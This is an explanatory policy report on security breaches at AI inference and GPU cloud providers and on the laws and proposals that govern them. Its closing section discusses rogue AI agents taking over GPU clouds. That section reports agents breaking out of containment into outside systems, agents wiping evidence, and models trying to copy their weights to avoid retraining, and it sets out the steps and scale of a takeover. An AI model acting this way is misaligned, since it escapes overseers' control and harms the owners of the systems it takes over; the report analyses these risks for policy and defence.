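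It isn't clear why Fireworks, an inference provider, held driver's licence data. Whittaker reports in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* that Uber referred questions from the news site TechCrunch to Fireworks, whose spokesperson did not address them. The drivers had chosen to work with Uber but had no say in which company ran its models.

Press reports on the later break-in do not name the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. Outsiders can't tell whether the provider is a neocloud, how the attackers got in, or whether the provider noticed them before Fireworks did.

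From there the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own programs. They accessed tens of thousands of files, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day but took much longer to find out what the attackers had taken. When it told Notion on the evening of November 2, the early view was that the incident affected only synthetic test data. On November 6 it warned that real customer records might be involved, and the list of stolen data was final on November 8, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

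Fireworks took almost two weeks to discover that its development machines might have held real people's conversations. The cloud provider's failure let the attackers in, but Fireworks decided what to keep on those machines. The stolen files included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI assistant, which Notion was using to show companies statistics about their AI use. Most of the records had no names, but they contained everything users had typed, including any passwords they had pasted in.

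A stricter contract might have helped a little. Da Costa argues in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that companies should put a rapid-notification clause in every supplier contract and restrict what suppliers can access. If the contract had required notice within 72 hours, Fireworks would have had to warn Notion almost a week sooner, but it couldn't have said whose chats were missing because it didn't yet know.

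The damage went further at Cursor, which had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. The attackers got that key from Fireworks, though it isn't clear in which break-in. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) reports that the key could only read files. That was a sensible precaution, but the files included records of old AI coding sessions, some with passwords and keys that nobody had removed. The attackers used these to get into other Cursor tools.

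On October 29 the attackers used another stolen credential to place an altered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding extension, in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and the attackers used it to try to gain lasting remote access to users' computers. Programming errors probably made this fail on many Windows and Mac machines, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Cursor had detected the earlier theft through its monitoring and revoked the Fireworks key, but the attackers already had the marketplace credential.

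Cursor therefore shares the blame with Fireworks, since it chose what the key could access and kept old credentials there. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor told users about the altered extension the next day. Cursor's report explaining Fireworks' part came out two weeks later. In the meantime, Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, a rival maker of AI coding tools, had linked the incident to Fireworks, though he called his information preliminary.

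Stronger security tools would have helped at only some of these points. Confidential computing might have stopped an intruder at the cloud provider from reading the memory of Fireworks' machines, but it would not have protected against the use of an employee's stolen credentials.

### The wider wave

Fireworks was one of many victims that autumn. Wiz, which called the wave "Black October", listed nine AI development platforms that had reported security incidents by October 30, and Infobae counted 14 a week later. The list has since grown to 15, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Wiz found no flaw common to all the break-ins and too little evidence to blame one group. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, though Fireworks attributes its case to criminals who were after money.

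Most of these platforms host customers' applications or run models for them, and few rent out large GPU clusters. Wiz also noted social media reports of an attack on RunPod, a GPU cloud, but nobody had confirmed them. The wave is more direct evidence about companies that sit between GPU clouds and their final users than about neoclouds.

In many cases the attackers wanted keys that let a program use an AI model and charge the cost to the key's owner. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. Wiz followed two keys that attackers had stolen from companies through one of the affected platforms. Within 30 minutes of getting each key, the attackers tested it with a single request from a home internet address. They used one key lightly for a few days, perhaps to check that it still worked, and then made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours.

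The other key had restrictions on it and resurfaced after a week, apparently held by resellers. A single address then made around 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, or 36 a second, and more than a million of them succeeded. Wiz estimates that the two companies' bills came to over $100,000 at list prices.

Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant investigated larger losses, in which the bill reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the best models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone supplying Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million on one victim's account in less than eight hours. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in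 that much, so a victim can lose far more than the thief gains.

A breach at Railway, a company that hosts applications, shows how contracts divide such losses. An intruder entered its systems on October 20 through a previously unknown flaw and could decrypt the stored settings of up to 100,000 customer workspaces. The stolen keys led to an estimated $740,000 in unauthorised use of AI models. Amazon and Google have begun refunding customers under their fraud policies, and OpenAI is reviewing claims case by case. OpenRouter is holding customers to its no-refund terms. Railway has promised to cover whatever the model companies don't refund.

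Railway's promise supports the market view, because a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to pay even where the contract may not require it. Without that promise, whether a customer got its money back would have depended on which model company had issued the stolen key, something few customers can have thought about when they signed up.

### What customers cannot inspect

Notion could have asked Fireworks for its audit reports, questioned its security staff and put strict terms in the contract. But Notion had no contract with the cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, so it had no right to inspect that company. Even a thorough buyer could have approved the service that customers use without asking where Fireworks ran its experiments.

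The same problem affected customers of the web hosting platform Vercel in 2026. ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far* describes how attackers broke into Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and from there got into the employee's work account and some customers' settings. A customer could have checked Vercel's servers and every hosting company they relied on, and still missed a tool that one employee had connected to a work account.

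Defenders of the market view can answer that contracts pass duties from one supplier to the next. A buyer can require its supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers and to name them. Large customers should do this. But each company then has to check the next one, and Fireworks may have had no better view inside its cloud provider than Notion had inside Fireworks. People at the end of the chain, such as Uber's drivers, have no contract in which to demand these terms.

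Small customers can rarely inspect even their direct supplier. Zeabur, a hosting platform popular with people who build software by instructing AI models, listed only seven employees. Attackers broke into it in August 2026 and again in October, when they exposed 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million records of customers' settings, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Zeabur says that credentials stolen in August may have made the October attack possible. A hobbyist with an account could have asked Zeabur how it cleaned up after the August attack, but could hardly have sent testers to check the answer.

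Customers of any size can still limit the damage from a break-in. They can send suppliers less data, give each supplier a key with as little access as possible, and set spending limits on their AI accounts. Fireworks also warns that deleting a key from a hosting platform doesn't cancel it, and that customers must revoke it with the company that issued it. These steps take little effort and would have reduced the harm at Cursor in particular, but they don't make the supplier any more secure.

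### Customers who left

The best reply in defense of the market view is that customers did punish Fireworks. Notion disconnected on the morning of November 3, before Fireworks had warned it that real records might be missing. It deleted its files there and, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, ended all dealings with the company, even though it had to suspend the feature that depended on Fireworks. Uber cut its data connections in October, and Cursor moved its model traffic to other providers.

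OpenAI did much the same a year earlier. In November 2025 an attacker copied the names and email addresses of some OpenAI users from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer site. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began to review its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties*. The review probably did more for security than dropping Mixpanel, since it could catch weak suppliers before they lost data.

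These customers left after the theft, so leaving could protect only the data they hadn't yet sent. Losing customers can still deter other providers from weak security if the losses are large enough. Zeabur announced within a week of its October breach that it would close, though it also blamed the growing complexity of its systems. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and UNN, citing Bloomberg, reports that it is negotiating new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, about twice its July valuation. The talks may fail, and investors may have reassuring information about its repairs. On present evidence, though, two break-ins in a month have reduced the company's value by less than its growth has increased it.

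Customers can also leave an inference provider much more easily than a GPU cloud. Several companies sell access to the same open-weight models, so a customer can often switch by changing a few settings. A developer halfway through a training run on thousands of rented GPUs would have to find an equally large cluster elsewhere while such clusters are scarce. It might also still owe years of payments on the old one, so its bargaining power is greatest before it signs the contract.

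## The case for legal duties

If an intruder hijacks a GPU cluster and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital has no contract with the cluster's owner, so it can't demand better security or switch providers. To protect such victims, supporters of legal duties for GPU cloud providers argue for a minimum security standard that every provider must meet, even if its customers would accept less.

Neoclouds compete on price and speed rather than security, because customers mostly can't tell which ones are secure. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe the likely result. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell for that, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Similarly, a neocloud that rebuilds every server between tenants has higher costs than one that doesn't,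 and customers who can't see the difference won't pay more for the safer one.

Better information would not solve the whole problem, because even a fully informed customer has little reason to pay for the hospital's protection.

The law can address these two problems in different ways. It can require providers to disclose security flaws and break-ins so that buyers can choose better. To protect outsiders, it has to set a security standard or make providers liable for the damage. Liability is a weak deterrent for an indebted neocloud that would go bankrupt before paying damages, and the hospital might never learn which cluster the attack came from.

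The market has not failed as badly as one would expect from Akerlof's model. CoreWeave gave up shared Kubernetes clusters and the providers in the SemiAnalysis audit made their repairs, though no law required either. But SemiAnalysis has no obligation to repeat the audit.

### What European law requires

The EU already sets a legal minimum. Its NIS2 Directive covers 18 sectors and puts cloud computing and data-centre services among the most critical. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them for being late.

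NIS2 generally applies to companies that have at least 50 staff, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Zeabur, the hosting platform with seven listed employees, would probably not have been covered. Stricter supervision starts at 250 staff, or at a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Because GPUs are expensive, a neocloud can reach this upper tier with only a few dozen employees.

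The Commission spelled out the required measures for cloud and data-centre companies in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which applies directly across the EU. These companies must install security patches within a reasonable time, or write down why they have not. They must also divide their networks according to risk, keep the administrators' network separate from the one in daily use, test their own security and check their suppliers. Most of the faults in the SemiAnalysis audit would probably breach at least one of these rules. However, "reasonable time" is vague enough for a provider that patches monthly to argue that it complies, though not for one running two-year-old software.

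A company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. It must also tell affected customers without undue delay. For a cloud company, a suspected malicious breach of the confidentiality of its customers' data counts as significant even if it affects only one customer.

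National authorities can inspect upper-tier companies at random, order audits and scan their systems, so an authority could run much the same tests as SemiAnalysis. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For medium-sized companies, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. Directors must approve the security measures and can be personally liable if the company breaks the rules.

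NIS2 does not clearly cover large bare-metal contracts. It defines cloud computing as on-demand access to an elastic pool of "shareable" resources, and a cluster that one AI developer rents whole for five years hardly fits that definition. If the neocloud also rents its building, it could argue that it runs neither a cloud nor a data centre. A regulator would probably reject this argument, especially if the company also sells shared capacity, but the definition could be clearer.

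The EU's AI Act places a separate duty on AI developers, which it calls "providers". Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

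A developer that rents its servers still has this duty, so it must obtain the necessary security from the neocloud by contract. Article 55 therefore strengthens the position of security chiefs who already negotiate such terms. It does not help a tenant that runs its own small model on a neighboring cluster.

Banks and insurers have a more direct remedy under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires their contracts for technology that supports critical functions to let them inspect and audit the supplier. This gives banks a right to the kind of access that Notion lacked to Fireworks' cloud provider, though only large financial firms are likely to use it often.

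The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, giving an early warning within 24 hours, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They must also inform affected users. Standalone cloud services generally fall outside the act, but a neocloud should get quicker warnings about the chips and software it buys. The main product requirements take effect in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

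### The British Bill

Britain still uses rules based on the EU's older directive. Cloud platforms must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report within 72 hours any incident that significantly affects the continuity of their service, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A neocloud may therefore not have to report the theft of a model if the thief copies it without interrupting the service.

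The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten this. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). By the autumn it had reached Report Stage in the House of Lords, one of the last steps before becoming law.

Companies covered by the Bill would have 24 hours to notify their regulator of an incident and 72 hours to send a full report. The worst breaches could cost them £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Data centres would also have to tell customers about incidents that may affect the systems they host, according to the trade publication Capacity.

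Data centres are new to British cyber regulation. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise any with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Eight or nine of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, at roughly 120 kilowatts each, would reach the lower threshold. Foreign operators would have the same duties if they provide the service in Britain.

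A neocloud that leases space in somebody else's building would mostly have the cloud duties, and its landlord would have the data-centre duties. A neocloud that owns its building might have both sets of duties for the same operations. Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that only support another regulated service, which seems sensible as long as one regulator remains clearly in charge of the whole site.

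The Bill would change little on the day it becomes law. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* expects secondary legislation to bring the Bill's duties into force, with codes of practice and time for operators to prepare, and Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) anticipates full effect by 2028. Ministers will probably use that later legislation to settle the details of security requirements and reporting thresholds, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, written during the Lords stages. It is therefore too early to tell whether a provider that leaves a default partition on would be breaking the new law.

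The AI break-ins of 2026 have also drawn the Bill into a wider argument. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctions or someone uses it as a weapon, but the government resisted. On October 12 the government promised to explore strengthening the Bill and to look at how companies could report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later it tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

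Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, saw little firm commitment in the October 12 announcement. She pointed out that incident reporting might apply only to victims, not to AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the July attack, such a rule would have required a report from Hugging Face, which couldn't identify the intruder, but not from OpenAI, which held the logs that explained the attack.

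Two other British measures affect cloud companies. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the Treasury has named nine suppliers, including four large cloud and technology companies, as "critical third parties", and regulators will oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. This protects the banks that use those services but does little about a badly run cluster that no bank uses. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced plans to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks. That duty would not apply if someone quietly took over GPUs without demanding a ransom.

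### The gaps in American law

The United States, where many neoclouds have their headquarters, has no general security standard for cloud companies. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. These rules cover CoreWeave but not unlisted neoclouds. A break-in that harms only people with no connection to the company may not be material, so even a listed company might not have to disclose it.

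In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents to the government. The Atlantic Council noted in March 2026 that the final rule had slipped to May, and it isn't clear when companies will have to comply.

The closest thing to a rule for GPU clouds is a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal on identifying foreign customers. It would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify these customers' identities and collect their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyber attacks. No final rule appears to have been issued. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025, but did not revoke the older order behind the identity checks at that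 time.

The proposal concerns customers' identity much more than providers' security. It would improve security somewhat, since several attacks in the SemiAnalysis audit worked only for someone who was already a tenant. But a criminal can rent through a front company or steal an honest tenant's password, and a provider that identifies every customer can still leave its management network open.

State laws on frontier AI impose almost no duties on compute providers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report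 safety incidents. Frontier AI legislation in Illinois also targets developers.

California came close to regulating providers in 2024. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out very large clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the later SB 53 left out these duties.

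| Law | Status in late 2026 | Who has the duty | Main duty | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 and its implementing regulation | In force, with some late national laws | Medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies | Security measures, incident warning in 24 hours | National authority and affected customers |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Protect the model and its infrastructure, report serious incidents | AI Office |
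| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force, the rest from December 2027 | Makers of hardware and software | Report flaws under attack in 24 hours | EU and national cyber agencies, affected users |
| UK: 2018 regulations | In force | Cloud platforms, except small ones | Security measures, disruptive incidents in 72 hours | Regulator |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Cloud platforms and larger data centres | Security measures, incident notice in 24 hours | Regulator and affected customers |
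| US: securities rules | In force | Listed companies | Disclose material incidents in four business days | Investors |
| US: customer identification | Proposed in 2024 | American cloud companies and foreign resellers | Verify foreign customers | Commerce Department |
| California: SB 53 | In force | AI developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | The public and the state |
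| New York: RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Large AI developers | Report safety incidents in 72 hours | The state |

None of these laws clearly obliges a provider to warn the strangers whom an intruder is attacking from its cluster.

### How the duties divide after a breach

A hypothetical case shows how the European rules apply together. A privately owned American neocloud has 180 employees, a turnover of €90 million and GPUs worth €400 million. Its only European site is in Finland, where it rents a cluster to an AI developer that serves a frontier model to European users. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the neocloud's staff discover that an intruder has used an administrator's stolen key to copy files from storage. The files may include the model's weights and records of users' chats.

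The neocloud falls into NIS2's upper tier because of its turnover and assets, despite its small staff. It must warn the Finnish authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and send the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must tell the developer without undue delay, both under NIS2 and, because the chats contain personal data, under the EU's data protection law. If the authority finds that one unprotected key opened everything, it can fine the company up to €10 million. (2% of turnover would be only €1.8 million, and the higher figure applies.)

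Suppose the neocloud tells the developer about the breach on Monday evening. The developer decides how its users' data are processed, so it has until Thursday evening to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may also have to warn the users.

The developer's duty to tell the AI Office about the stolen weights is less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and a theft may not yet have had any. But the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits signatories to report the theft of weights within five days, so a signatory would report by Saturday evening.

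The AI Office can then ask whether the developer protected the model adequately. Article 55 expressly covers the physical infrastructure, so having rented the servers is a weak defence. The developer could point to its contract, its tests of the cluster and its encryption of the weights. If it never checked the neocloud, it could itself be fined.

So each company answers to a different authority for the same stolen key. But the developer's reports depend on what the neocloud can find out, and an investigation can take much longer than any reporting deadline allows, as it did at Fireworks. A developer should therefore insist on access to the neocloud's logs after a breach, as well as a promise of prompt notice.

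If the intruder had copied nothing and only used idle GPUs to attack a hospital, the neocloud would probably still have to report the intrusion, because someone with an administrator's key could also shut down the cluster. But the neocloud would be reporting because of the danger to the cluster, and the Finnish authority would have to work out who else was at risk.

### Proposals for stronger rules

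The best-known security standard for AI models comes from the research institute RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
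| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on routine work | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels address the complaint that "adequate" protection is meaningless. A regulator could require level 3 for one class of models and level 4 for a more dangerous class, and hire testers with the budget that matches each level. The worst cluster in the SemiAnalysis audit would probably fall short of level 2, since the testers built a working attack on it in an afternoon. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was unachievable in 2024 and that developers would need government help to reach it.

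The levels are less useful for the rest of a GPU cloud's work. They are designed to protect model weights, so they offer little guidance on a cluster that runs only open-weight models but holds a bank's records or could be used to launch attacks. They also rate attackers partly by the amount of human labour available to them, and AI agents are making that labour cheaper. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, which is more than the number of people assumed in a level 4 attack, although the agents had far less skill and support than a state agency.

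Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues want governments to regulate AI partly through the companies that supply its computing power. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), they describe four roles for these companies. As securers, the companies would protect the models and data on their machines. As record keepers, they would track who their large customers are and how much computing power each one uses, and share some of this information with governments. As verifiers, they would check some of what customers claim about their work, and as enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the law.

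The role of securer requires the least change from providers, because they already control the buildings, networks and hypervisors. Record keeping is also practical, since they already meter usage for billing. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can often tell large-scale training from other work by the number of chips, the time and the network traffic, without reading the customer's data.

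A record-keeping duty could be limited to very few customers. An Nvidia H100 GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million GPU-hours, or some 32,000 GPUs running for three months. Only a handful of companies rent on that scale, so a government could watch them closely without burdening university laboratories. But a threshold this high would exclude a criminal who rents fifty GPUs to attack other tenants. Record keeping is mainly a way to oversee AI developers, and the case for requiring providers to secure their compute doesn't depend on it.

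The Atlantic Council emphasizes disclosure most. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to give CVE numbers to critical flaws in their clouds even when customers have nothing to fix, but they decide which flaws are critical. A flaw without a CVE number can't enter the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. No one systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others, although clouds often share open-source software and designs.

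It recommends that the White House's cyber office lead a system for sharing data on cloud flaws, common misconfigurations and attackers' methods. It also calls on Congress to revive the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents until the government dissolved it in early 2025, and to give the board the power to demand evidence. And it recommends that the government set up a warning centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. But companies that share warnings want legal protection, and the American law that provides it has been extended only until the end of September 2026.

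These proposals would help buyers and investigators, but they set no minimum standard for clouds. The worst faults in the SemiAnalysis audit were often bad settings rather than product flaws, so CVE numbers would not have revealed them. Data on misconfigurations would be more useful than CVE numbers, provided that clouds reported their own misconfigurations honestly.

### Objections

Many security specialists worry that companies will satisfy the law without becoming secure, as they already can with private certificates. NCC Group, a British security company, has asked whether the Bill's requirements will "translate into measurable improvements", according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. The worry is justified, although NCC Group would gain from a law that required more testing.

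Legal duties should cover providers' actual security as well as their paperwork. A regulator could require providers to prevent any tenant from reading or controlling another's environment, then check by renting two accounts and trying to attack one from the other. A national authority could afford to test as many clusters as SemiAnalysis did, including those of providers that would rather not take part. The testers would need the freedom to try new attacks, because a fixed test goes out of date.

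Small providers reasonably complain that rules favour hyperscalers. A company with thousands of security staff can easily write another report, but a neocloud with forty engineers may have to take two of them off patching to do it. The European Parliament's researchers noted that the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to expand computing capacity in the EU, left out a support scheme for smaller companies that was in the Commission's preferred plan.

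Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a company with few employees can run a very large cluster, and most of the necessary repairs identified in the audit were cheap. A better rule would tie the duties to the number of GPUs a provider rents out and whether tenants share them. Regulators could also accept one incident report in place of several, which would spare small providers work without lowering the standard.

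Providers might also move abroad. Training a model doesn't require a cluster near the users, so a developer could rent in a country with cheap power and few rules. NIS2 and the British Bill partly address this by covering foreign companies that serve their markets, and NIS2 makes them appoint a representative in the EU. These laws give regulators much less power over a cluster in the Gulf that trains a model for an American developer. Article 55 would still apply to that developer if it offered the model in Europe, which is a good reason to keep duties on both the provider and the developer.

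The United States has more leverage, because most of the best GPUs contain American technology and need a licence for export to some countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that made some large exports conditional on the receiving data centre meeting security standards. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Britain is trying to attract data centres and secure them at the same time. Under the Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, a "strategic" data centre can get priority for a grid connection if it passes five tests, one of which includes "above-baseline cyber standards" and sharing information with the National Cyber Security Centre. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) explains that power is the main constraint on building in Britain, so the offer is valuable and may persuade an ambitious operator more than a fine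 would. But the offer can't replace a legal minimum, because a careless provider that already has a connection can ignore it.

Customer checks also raise privacy concerns. A journalist, a dissident or a company with a secret product may have good reason not to tell a provider who they are or what they are computing. Governments could misuse a register of everyone who rents a GPU, and the register would be a target for theft. The Commerce Department's proposal would have made providers keep payment details and IP addresses for at least two years after an account closed.

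Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to the few customers who buy computing power at frontier scale, which would avoid most of the harm to privacy. Lawmakers could go further and forbid providers to inspect the content of customers' work without a court order. They could also leave identification out of a security law. A provider doesn't need to know a tenant's real name to give the tenant a separate control plane, replace a shared key or wipe a server when the tenant leaves.

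## Would a rogue agent take over a GPU cloud?

The threat from human criminals is enough to justify patching a cluster. Sutskever's appeal is urgent because he predicts that rogue agents will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

To take over a GPU cloud, a rogue agent must seek to keep running outside its operator's control, obtain model weights it can run, gain control of enough GPUs to run them, and stay unnoticed long enough to do something with them. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single day in July 2026, so even a small chance per agent can add up. A more capable model would also be better at all of the last three steps, so the danger could rise quickly.

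### How far agents have got

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types of activity that news reports tend to conflate. An agent breaks in when it enters a system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. Both have happened. The other two types are full escape, in which a copy of the model runs somewhere its developer can't switch it off, and insider infiltration. These are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

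An agent can break into outside systems without first having to escape containment. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes how one of Meta's models got into another company's systems during a security test and made changes there. An outside testing firm had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, so it had no barrier to get past. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into outside systems, and by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

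None of this was a full escape. The July agents used other companies' machines, but they earned nothing, bought no computing power and did not replicate, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. OpenAI was still running their models, so it could stop the agents by ending the runs. If a copy had been running on someone else's GPUs, OpenAI would have had to find it and persuade the owner to turn it off.

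### Whether an agent would try

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no evidence that models released up to October 2025 had spontaneously tried to copy themselves. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. This was serious misbehaviour, but it wasn't an attempt to set up a copy elsewhere.

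Researchers can provoke models into trying to copy their own weights. According to Platformer, when Anthropic's tests led Claude Opus 4 to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it, the model tried to steal and back up its weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on an older model, Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. These results show that a model can behave this way under pressure that somebody has arranged, but they give little indication of how often such pressure arises by accident.

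The July agents had the narrower aim of finding out how a test scored them. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. That fairly describes their motive, but they still broke into a stranger's servers because they thought it would help with a task. An agent with a large enough task could want a few hundred GPUs for the same reason, even if it did not care whether it survived.

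According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR studied Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to acquire more computing power. This is weaker evidence than an observed case, because METR was judging what the models could plausibly do.

An agent that takes GPUs for a task may give them up when the task ends, whereas the takeover that Sutskever fears would continue. Air and colleagues make the standard argument that this difference will disappear, because developers are training agents to pursue longer and longer goals, and an agent with a long goal does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. They concede that current systems may not have any lasting motive to replicate. Of the four conditions, this one has the least direct evidence.

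### Weights it can run

A rogue agent can run its own model only if it can copy the weights out of its developer's systems. An agent normally has no access to the weights, because it sends text to a model on another server and gets text back, much as a customer does.

Probably no weights got out in July. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* considers an escape unlikely but asks OpenAI to show that none occurred. The request is reasonable, because the agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on July 19. OpenAI should be able to check using records of outgoing traffic. Sending a 1,000 GB file at a steady 1 gigabit a second takes more than two hours, so a developer that limits and records traffic from the servers holding its weights has a good chance of catching the theft.

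An agent can avoid the problem by using weights that anyone can download. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, an agent told to copy a model from one machine to another worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the same model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead.

A rogue agent that can't steal its own weights could run an open model instead, though that model might not share its aims and would probably be less capable. In late 2025, AISI put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. If that still holds, the agent could set up helpers roughly as good as itself within a year of its own release. Developers can protect their own weights, but they can't stop an agent from running an open model.

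### An illustration of scale

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 GB. A server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold one copy with a little left over for running it. A cluster of 1,000 of these GPUs, or 125 servers, could hold about 125 copies.

One byte per parameter is a realistic figure. The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB.

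One copy can serve several agents at once, so there could be many more agents than copies. If each copy served ten agents, 1,000 GPUs could run 1,250 agents, about as many as OpenAI's swarm in July. The agents would work more slowly if each had a lot to read. Even so, a medium-sized neocloud has enough GPUs for a swarm that could do real damage.

### Control of enough GPUs

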